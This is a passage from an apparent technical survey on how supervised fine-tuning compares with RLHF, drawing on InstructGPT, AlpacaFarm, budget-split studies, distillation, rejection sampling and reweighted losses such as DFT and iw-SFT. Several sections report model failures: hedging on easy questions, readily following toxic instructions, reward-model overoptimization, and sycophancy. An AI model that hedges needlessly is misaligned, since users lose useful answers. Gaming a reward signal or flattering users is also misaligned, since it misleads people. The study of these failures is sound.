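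A well-chosen prompt gave GPT-3 some of SFT's gain without any fine-tuning. The InstructGPT paper ranks the prompted model below the SFT model, but InstructGPT beat both by about the same margin, which suggests that the two were close.

The InstructGPT paper's best-known result is weak evidence about the effect of RLHF alone. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which is over 100 times as large. But GPT-3 had no instruction training, so the result reflects the combined effect of demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning.

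The test prompts were ones customers had written for earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. When OpenAI repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, the results changed little, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 did not depend on the particular labelers who supplied the training data, since held-out labelers preferred it at about the same rate. The reward model predicted the preferences of its training labelers with 72.4 percent accuracy and those of held-out labelers with 69.6 percent, close to the rate at which two training labelers agreed with each other.

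### Other differences between the two models

| | SFT baseline | Added for InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a written answer | 12,725 | – |
| Prompts with ranked answers | – | 33,207 |
| Prompts without human labels | – | 31,144 |
| Computation (petaflop/s-days) | 4.9 | 60 |

The rankings took a lot of labor, since labelers read and graded four to nine answers per prompt, or between 133,000 and 299,000 answers for the reward model's training set. A fair control would have had them spend those hours writing more demonstrations for customers' prompts and then used SFT to train a model on the larger set, but OpenAI reported no such model. The extra computation alone probably matters less than the labor, because without new demonstrations SFT could only have used it to repeat the existing ones.

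OpenAI's earlier summarization project had the same gap. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collecting the comparisons took thousands of labeler hours, and the researchers considered it too expensive to pay labelers to spend as long writing summaries for a supervised baseline. InstructGPT was the fairer test in one respect, because the same team of labelers supplied its demonstrations and its comparisons, whereas the summarization project's supervised model learned from summaries by Reddit users.

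At 6.7 billion parameters, the model trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries than the supervised model, and this explained about a third of the gap between their summarization results. With length held constant, labelers still preferred the comparison-trained model's summaries to the human-written references about 65 percent of the time.

The researchers also tried both models on news articles, which neither had been trained to summarize. On a scale from 1 to 7, the model trained on comparisons averaged 5.25 and the supervised model 4.41. The comparison-trained model's summaries were again longer, at 175 characters against 127. The extra length accounts for between a fifth and a half of the difference in ratings, judging by how much each model's ratings rose with length. The rest of the difference suggests that the model learned something from comparisons that applies to summaries in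 general, not just to summaries of Reddit posts.

### Fairer comparisons

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the whole pipeline from a single set of instructions. It used 10,000 demonstrations for SFT, comparisons on another 10,000 instructions, and 20,000 more instructions without labels for PPO. Because they all came from the same set, the later stages could not benefit from prompts closer to what users ask, as InstructGPT's may have.

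PPO raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model against Davinci003, an OpenAI model, from 44 to 55 percent. The researchers also used the comparisons without a reward model, by continuing SFT on the preferred answer in each pair, but PPO was the most effective method they tested. However, PPO also had the 20,000 extra prompts, so it is unclear how much of the 11-point gain came from them and how much from reinforcement learning.

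Dubois and colleagues mention as a reason for doubt that Davinci003 was the only model in OpenAI's instruct series that used PPO, and that its predecessor, Davinci002, already worked very well.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) used smaller models to run the control that InstructGPT lacked. In *Balancing the Budget*, they fixed a budget of up to 20,000 training examples and varied the split between demonstrations and comparisons. They tested summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and school math in over 1,000 training runs, mainly on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

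With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With more, the best results came from mixing demonstrations with a larger number of comparisons, for example in a ratio of one to three. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples in that ratio did about as well as 20,000 examples of which three-quarters were demonstrations. InstructGPT's demonstrations and rankings happen to be in a similar ratio, although each ranking took more work than a single comparison.

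Spending the whole budget on comparisons worked badly, especially in math. The base model often answered a problem with a single word or phrase, and training on comparisons did not reliably teach it to write out the steps in the required format. Results on analytical benchmarks improved by 15 to 20 percent when less than a tenth of the budget was spent on demonstrations before the comparisons.

These results assume that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. The researchers cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison, so the assumption is reasonable for short answers. When they varied the relative costs, demonstrations worked better only when the budget was small or they were much cheaper than comparisons.

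Raghavendra and colleagues used DPO and a similar method, so comparisons can help more than additional demonstrations even without PPO. The size of the advantage is less certain because GPT-4o judged the summarization and helpfulness tests. In math, even the best split between demonstrations and comparisons was only modestly better than SFT alone.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Comparisons may be useful because people can recognize a good answer more easily than they can write one. Touvron and colleagues compared this to art, which people can appreciate and critique without being accomplished artists.

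*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains the difference between writing and judging in terms of search. A writer has to find a good text among a vast number of possible ones, while a judge only has to assess one text. Anyone who can judge could in principle write by proposing answers and testing each one, but the search might take far too long. For open-ended requests, judges are only approximately right, so using them to select answers raises average quality but does not guarantee a correct answer.

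Memory can create a similar difference. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares it to the way picking a name from a list is easier than remembering it unaided.

Training a model to imitate good answers does not necessarily make it good at ranking answers. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) compared imitation with preference training for this task. Preference training did much better when the answers varied in quality by degree, but about the same when they were simply right or wrong.

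The summarization project found a similar weakness. When labelers compared two summaries from models trained on human feedback, the supervised model assigned the higher probability to the one they preferred no more than half the time. The reward model scored the preferred summary higher 62 percent of the time. An answer's probability under an SFT model is thus a poor measure of quality once all the candidates are fairly good.

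#### A test of the explanation

The explanation is harder to apply to models. A reward model learns from comparisons, so it cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. The answers that a language model samples later add no human judgments, because the reward model scores them. DPO trains directly on the comparisons and should lose nothing by skipping the reward model and the sampling. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions both methods produce the same model.

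In practice, training a reward model first worked better than training directly on human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues tested both methods by fine-tuning open Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO each time so that the algorithm would not differ. They trained one model directly on the comparisons. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 new summaries of each post, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new training pair. The second method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge.

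Nearly tripling the number of posts used for new samples barely improved the results. Extra prompts alone are therefore unlikely to explain InstructGPT's lead, although OpenAI's additional prompts also came from a different source than most of its demonstrations.

The researchers suggest that a good judge is simpler than a good writer, so a model can learn to judge from fewer comparisons. The second step then only has to search among writers that a simple judge would rate highly. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the language model was just as useful for picking the best of several summaries.

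This explanation predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested that in two ways:

| Task | Why judging should be no easier | Gain from the reward model and new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word summaries | There is hardly any text to plan | About 1 point at most |
| Summaries scored by word overlap with a reference | The judge has to know the reference, and could simply copy it | None |

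Both results fit the prediction, but the evidence is limited. All the experiments involved summarization, and language models or a formula did the final judging. The experiments also compared two ways of using comparisons, so they do not measure how much either improves on SFT.

A model trained with DPO can also act as a judge, since its probabilities imply a score for each answer. Swamy and colleagues found that such judges predicted new comparisons less accurately than separate reward models, and concluded that this was because the judges had to learn the harder task of writing answers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

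Razin and colleagues trained a DPO-style judge and a separate reward model to recognize a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Finding such a route is generally much harder than checking one. The DPO-style judge was right on 99.3 percent of new test pairs and the reward model on 98.0 percent, but the DPO-style judge could not produce a single correct route.

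One explanation for the weakness of DPO-style judges is that they rely on exact wording. Raising the score of one answer may leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. If this is right, a separate reward model helps partly because of how it computes scores, whether or not judging is easier than writing. The experiment with two-word answers does not settle the matter, because such short answers may also leave less room for misleading differences in wording.

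#### Where judging stops being easier

Comparisons offer little advantage for questions like an architect's year of birth. Someone checking the answer must know the year or look it up, and could then write the answer just as easily. The word-overlap experiment was similar in that the judge needed the reference.

For other tasks, people may be unable to judge the answer. OpenAI generally told its labelers to skip evaluations that required expertise they did not have. A reward model trained on the remaining judgments still scores answers on specialist topics, but without direct evidence of what a competent judge would prefer.

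How hard judging is also depends on the task. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) accepts that checking one answer is usually easier than producing one, but argues that listing every acceptable answer in advance is hard. Someone comparing two stories can recognize a good ending they had not thought of, but they would have to think of it first to include it in a complete list of acceptable endings. The paper also cites a case where language models were better at writing test oracles, which specify the correct result of a software test, than at classifying which oracles were correct.

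Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage of a separate judge to also disappear with unlimited comparisons, because the data would then determine the best writer directly. In their experiments, however, the advantage stayed about the same as they used more of the available data.

### Mistakes that better rankings would not catch

InstructGPT sometimes answered questions as if their false premises were true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories, including that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that few training prompts contained false premises. If so, more careful ranking would not have helped, because labelers can mark down these answers only if the training prompts include questions that produce them. The researchers recommend having people search for prompts that make the model fail.

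The model also followed harmful instructions too readily. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but had no advantage without that instruction. When told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. OpenAI had put helpfulness first in its training data, so the model had learned to do what users asked. The SFT model was the least toxic of the three, but labelers liked its outputs least, possibly because they were very short or degenerate.

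InstructGPT also hedged on easy questions, for a different reason. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed factors such as the weight of the ball, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. OpenAI had told labelers to reward humility about what the model knows, and the researchers suspect that the reward model learned to score cautious answers higher in general. Since PPO amplifies even small differences in score, a slight bonus for cautious wording could make the model hedge on easy questions as well as hard ones. Labelers could correct this by ranking direct answers above hedged ones whenever a question has a clear answer.

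PPO fine-tuning also made the model worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation from French to English. When OpenAI mixed pretraining text into PPO, all of these losses shrank and the commonsense score rose above GPT-3's, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 in translation and on two reading tests, SQuADv2 and DROP.

### When the score and the preference come apart

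Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce answers that score highly, and some answers score highly because the reward model overrates them. Suppose a model writes eight equally good answers, and the reward model's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the highest-scoring answer is overrated by about 0.7. Training that repeatedly favors the top answers therefore also favors those the reward model overrates.

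In the summarization project, OpenAI measured this by training models against an early reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labelers' preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell while the predicted preference kept rising, so higher scores eventually went with worse summaries. The final reward models were still biased toward longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the improved version 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for people.

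Inconsistent labels seem to contribute to this kind of overoptimization. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated feedback from a single GPT-4 prompt could give qualitatively different results from human feedback. To imitate human labelers more closely, they used 13 simulated judges and reversed a quarter of the verdicts at random. With these changes, their simulator, AlpacaFarm, reproduced the overoptimization seen with human feedback.

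Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, can arise even when the reward model is accurate. If people prefer sycophantic answers, as participants in the 2026 *PRISM-X* experiment tended to, a reward model that correctly predicts their preferences will reward sycophancy. More comparisons from the same people would reinforce the problem. Labelers would need instructions to value accuracy over agreement, and enough knowledge to notice when the two conflict.

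RLHF can also make a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, because it concentrates probability on the highest-scoring ones. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) reports that RLHF generalized better than SFT to unfamiliar inputs but produced much less varied outputs. InstructGPT showed a similar narrowing in a social bias test that compared the probabilities of paired sentences. When told to be respectful, it favored one sentence in each pair more strongly, whether or not that sentence expressed a stereotype. SFT on one answer per prompt also reduces variety, so adding RLHF may reduce it further.

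## Repairing supervised training with model-written answers and altered losses

Developers can improve SFT without a separate preference stage by having a stronger model or the model in training write the answers instead of labelers. They can also change the loss to give some tokens more weight than others.

### Copying a stronger model

According to Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, most methods for making training data with language models start by gathering prompts, having an existing model answer them, and discarding the answers that look poor. Training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher) is a form of distillation. It addresses the uneven quality of human demonstrations because a single teacher writes in one style, and each answer costs little. But the teacher's mistakes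 are also consistent, so a student can learn them as easily as the rest.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the teacher model's ability the student model learns. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

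The style had transferred. Before the training, LLaMA wrote a list in 13 percent of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so in 81 percent, almost as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. But when the researchers asked how one family of reinforcement learning algorithms improves on another, the trained model copied ChatGPT's layout of overview, list and summary and got the content completely wrong.

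Scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual questions, show the same gap. The targeted data consisted of 6,000 short factual questions that ChatGPT wrote and answered.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Targeted questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The models may have scored lower after broad training because the conversations taught them a chattier style and the test requires an exact match, rather than because they lost knowledge. The 6,000 targeted examples probably raised scores mainly by teaching the models to state briefly what they already knew, since so small a set can contain few of the facts in the test. Gudibande and colleagues take a similar view of fine-tuning in general, and found that a larger base model helped much more than additional ChatGPT answers.

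### Copying worked solutions

Later distillation results look better partly because the data changed. Developers now often train only on solutions that include the reasoning and whose final answer a program has checked. Lin and colleagues used such data to make SFT match reinforcement learning on Sokoban and the card game. Their teacher, a Qwen3-8B model already trained on each task, made 16 attempts at every problem.

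The students in these experiments learned more than a style. A written solution shows a procedure that the student can apply to a new problem, whereas the answer to a factual question shows only the fact. The result is compatible with the 2023 findings because each student copied a teacher on one narrow task, which had also worked for Natural Questions. The newer students also started from better base models. Neither result suggests a weak base model can acquire all of a stronger model's abilities from a modest set of answers.

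### Keeping the model's own best answers

Developers can also train a model on its own answers. In rejection sampling, they draw several answers to each prompt from the current model, score them with a checker or a reward model, and run SFT on the best ones. The new model can then generate answers for another round.

Suppose the model that is careful 70 percent of the time writes 100 answers, and a checker passes 90 percent of the careful ones and 20 percent of the careless ones. Then 63 careful and 6 careless answers pass. A model that fits these answers is careful 91 percent of the time, and a second round raises this to 98 percent. All of the improvement comes from the checker's verdicts, since nobody wrote better demonstrations between rounds.

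SFT on filtered answers is therefore not imitation of people alone. *Iterative Deployment* makes the point precisely: *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that if the current model writes *N* answers and *N*₊ of them pass, then

$$
\nabla J = -\frac{N_+}{N}\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{SFT}}
$$

The left side is the update direction of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest. The right side is the SFT update on the answers that passed, multiplied by the pass rate. If a quarter of the answers pass, the REINFORCE step points the same way as the SFT step and is a quarter of its size. When the filter is a reward model trained on human comparisons, it brings people's preferences into the training, along with any bias toward long or flattering answers.

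A more general result covers filters that give scores instead of verdicts. Let *q* be the distribution the answers come from, whether a labeler or a model wrote them, and let *w* be the weight that the loss gives each answer. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) shows that weighted SFT fits the model to a distribution proportional to their product:

$$
p_{\mathrm{target}}(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\,w(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} q(y' \mid x)\,w(x,y')}
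$$

With equal weights, the target is *q*, as in ordinary SFT. If the SFT model writes the answers and the weight is *e* to the power *r*/β, the target is the ideal solution of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, without the pretraining term. SFT can therefore have the same target as RLHF in principle, but that target gives no probability to answers that *q* never produces, and a finite sample misses those it rarely produces.

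Fresh samples help with this. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that without negative examples, training pulls the model toward the source of its data, which limits progress until the developer samples again. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report consistent results in *On the Generalization of SFT*, where they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 math problems and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks.

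| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.92 |
| SFT on supplied solutions | 18.01 |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampled once | 23.97 |
| PPO | 28.66 |
| GRPO | 32.00 |

GRPO is a relative of PPO that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. For the third row, the researchers drew four answers to each problem and kept the correct ones, about 140,000 in all. The model learned more from these than from the supplied solutions. PPO and GRPO did better still, but they also train on wrong answers, so we can't tell from the table how much of their lead comes from fresh samples.

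Filtering responses by a score improves only the qualities that the score measures. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained models on the highest-scoring response to each of 10,000 general prompts. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's result on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, fell from 62.2 to 54.9.

Lucky guesses are another problem. If a model has narrowed an architect's birth year down to ten equally likely years, there is an 81 percent chance that at least one of 16 samples is right. A checker that looks only for the correct year keeps that guess, and SFT then trains the model to guess with confidence. The developer can avoid this by adding a filter rule that also keeps "I don't know" when most of the samples are wrong.

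Filters usually need labels, such as correct answers or comparisons. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* proposes learning a reward model from the demonstrations alone, using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrated behavior. This extracts more from the same data, but it can't recover preferences that the demonstrations don't determine.

### Weighting tokens by the model's confidence

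Wu and colleagues' main proposal is a new loss, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT). For a demonstration with *T* tokens, where *p*<sub>t</sub> is the model's probability for the written token at position *t*, the loss is

$$
L_{\mathrm{DFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\ln p_t
$$

The symbol sg means that training treats the factor as a fixed weight. A token at probability 0.9 counts 90 times as much as one at 0.01. Focal loss does the reverse, giving more weight to low-probability tokens.

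Wu and colleagues justify this weight by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning. Suppose a model would write the demonstrated answer once in 1,000 attempts. Sampling from the model, rewarding only an exact match, and multiplying that reward by 1,000 would give the SFT update on average. They attribute unstable training and poor generalization to this multiplier, which is 1/*p* when the model writes the demonstrated answer with probability *p*, and cancel it by multiplying by *p*.

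The rewriting is correct, but it doesn't show that SFT has a fault. SFT never draws those samples, and the multiplier exactly offsets how rare they would be. The researchers themselves call the reinforcement learning view only a theoretical lens. What the new weight does is change the model that training aims for. Multiplying the slope of ln *p* by *p* gives the slope of *p* itself, so for 70 careful and 30 careless demonstrations, DFT acts like the loss

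$$
-\big(0.7\,p + 0.3\,(1-p)\big) = -0.3 - 0.4\,p
$$

This is lowest at *p* = 1. The ordinary loss reproduces the mixture, while DFT favors whatever is most common. That removes careless answers when they are a minority at each token. But DFT can also favor a careless stock phrase over careful answers that open in different ways, just as always picking the most probable token can. The same tendency would explain why DFT's answers were the least varied in the *SED-SFT* comparison.

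The gains over ordinary SFT were large on math. Each model was trained on 100,000 worked solutions, and the figures are average accuracy on the same five benchmarks.

| Model | Base (%) | SFT (%) | DFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

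DFT reached 35.43 percent when applied to the smaller Qwen model's own correct answers, compared with 32.00 percent for GRPO. However, the researchers sampled every answer at temperature 1, which favors a model whose probabilities are concentrated. Sampling the SFT models at a lower temperature might have closed part of the gap.

After DFT training, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". The model was no longer being pushed to match exact wording, which partly fixes the equal weighting of facts and synonyms. But DFT weights tokens by the model's confidence rather than their importance, so it also gives little weight to facts the model doesn't know. On Natural Questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24 to 36.62 percent, while DFT lowered it to 30.14 percent.

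### Weighting answers by how the model has changed

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, also start from reinforcement learning, but they ask how closely SFT approximates it. Let *R* be 1 for answers that pass a filter and 0 for the rest, and let *p*<sub>ref</sub> be the distribution the answers came from. The expected reward of the model in training is

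$$
\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[R(y)\,\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[R(y)\left(1 + \ln \frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)\right]
$$

because any positive number *u* is at least 1 + ln *u*. SFT on the answers that pass maximizes the right side, which guarantees a minimum for the left. The two sides agree when the ratio is 1. At a ratio of 2 the right side gives 1.69, and at 10 it gives only 3.30, so the guarantee weakens as training moves the model away from the source of its data.

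Their importance-weighted version, iw-SFT, multiplies the loss by that ratio, using recent values of the model's probabilities. The logarithm then approximates only the small change in the probabilities since those values were computed, which keeps the bound tight. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a version that computes the ratio for each token and keeps it between 0.2 and 1.8. The table compares the weights that a written token receives, with the model before fine-tuning as the reference.

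| Probability before training | Probability now | Ordinary SFT | DFT | iw-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

DFT gives almost no weight to an unlikely token, while iw-SFT starts with the ordinary weight and raises it if the model begins to learn the token. Neither weight depends on whether the answer is good. The filter selects for quality, which is why Qin and Springenberg's title refers to curated data.

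Qin and Springenberg report 66.7 percent on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, while *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports 17.64 percent for the same method on that test. This gap probably reflects the base models and training data more than the loss. Importance weights can vary wildly when two distributions differ a lot. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tries to stabilize them by tying the weights to the base model.

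Lin and colleagues tried another change to the loss, one that keeps the model close to its base during training. Models trained this way followed new instructions better than models trained with ordinary SFT on fixed prompts, but varying the prompts worked better still. Changing the loss can only reweight the training examples, and those did not include the new instructions.

### Why training on a model's own answers causes less forgetting

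Fine-tuning on one task can damage a model's performance on others. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares the damage from SFT with the damage from reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science questions and tool use, using the same prompts for both methods, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, kept nearly all of their old abilities, while the SFT models lost a good deal. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the difference.

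The KL divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting. In a small image-recognition experiment that could be run to completion, it accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, whichever method the researchers used. For the language models, it accounted for 71 percent. Lambert points out that this is practical, since a developer can estimate forgetting without testing the old tasks.

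The image experiment shows why SFT tends to move a model further. The network had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network gives "4" a probability of 70 percent, each of the other even digits 2.5 percent, and the odd digits 20 percent in total. Keeping only the correct answers raises "4" to 87.5 percent, a KL divergence of 0.22 from the original distribution. If the SFT data labels every even image "0", the network has to move all its probability to an answer that started at 2.5 percent, a divergence of 3.69. Both new distributions solve the task perfectly. The researchers prove that filtering by a yes-or-no reward always gives the distribution closest to the original in which every answer is correct.

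To find out whether negative examples also mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions:

| Method | Who writes the answers | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model in training | Yes | Low |
| SFT on its own correct answers, resampled throughout | The model in training | No | Low |
| Ordinary SFT | An outside source | No | High |
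| SimPO, a relative of DPO | Outside sources | Yes | High |

On-policy data, rather than the reinforcement learning algorithm itself, accounted for the difference in forgetting. In the image experiment, the researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the original network's own predictions, and SFT on those labels caused the least forgetting of all, less even than reinforcement learning.

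*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning reduces forgetting, but its evidence linking forgetting to KL divergence is weaker. The correlation was only 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting, though estimating the divergence from 100 examples may have obscured the relationship. On-policy training does not always prevent forgetting either, since InstructGPT's scores on several public tests fell during PPO. Shenfeld and colleagues worked with small models and acknowledge that they don't know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old abilities.

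### Correcting the student's own text

On-policy distillation combines the student's own writing with a teacher's guidance. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes its probabilities for the next token at every position in that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, often by lowering the reverse KL divergence at each position:

$$
\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\mathrm{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, p_{\mathrm{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)
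$$

Here *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> is what the student has written so far. If the student begins a translation with "Un" where the teacher would have written "Le", ordinary distillation doesn't teach it how to continue. On-policy distillation uses the teacher's probabilities after "Un", so the student practices continuing from its own words, which directly addresses exposure bias. It also gives feedback on every token, whereas a filter only accepts or rejects the whole answer.

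The teacher has to run throughout training, and the developer needs its probabilities, which Gudibande and colleagues note are usually not revealed by companies that sell access to a model. The student is also trained to match the teacher, so it learns the teacher's mistakes and isn't rewarded for surpassing it.

### What SFT does in current pipelines

Developers of reasoning models now commonly run SFT on verified solutions, then reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. In their 2026 study of solution variety, Zhang and colleagues list DeepSeek, Mistral AI, the Kimi team and Ai2, with its open OLMo 3, among those using this method. The solutions usually come from other models. Developers filter these solutions for correctness, then often select for readability, length or reward-model score. During reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a program that checks the final answer,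 whereas InstructGPT used a model of labelers' preferences.

*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI agents that carry out research tasks, describes SFT as a "cold start" that teaches basic skills before reinforcement learning. Recording every step of an expert's work on these tasks is slow and expensive, so developers use solutions from stronger models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, or train the model repeatedly on its own output. Qwen3-8B, which supplied Lin and colleagues' solutions, had itself learned from stronger models.

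Without this preparation, reinforcement learning often stalls on hard tasks because the model has too few successes to reinforce. But a long SFT stage can also limit later learning, and Zhang and colleagues say that DeepSeek, Meta and the Kimi and GLM-4.5 teams keep theirs light. The recipe also needs answers that a program can check. For a story or a letter to a landlord, people or a reward model still have to judge the answer.

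The choice of teacher still matters after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same number of puzzle solutions from either one teacher or twelve, then applied the same reinforcement learning on math. First-attempt accuracy on the MATH-500 problems was 34.14 percent with one teacher and 65.08 percent with twelve. The researchers credit the variety of the solutions, but in a separate experiment, selecting varied solutions from a single teacher produced much smaller gains. Some of the benefit of twelve teachers may therefore come from including better teachers.
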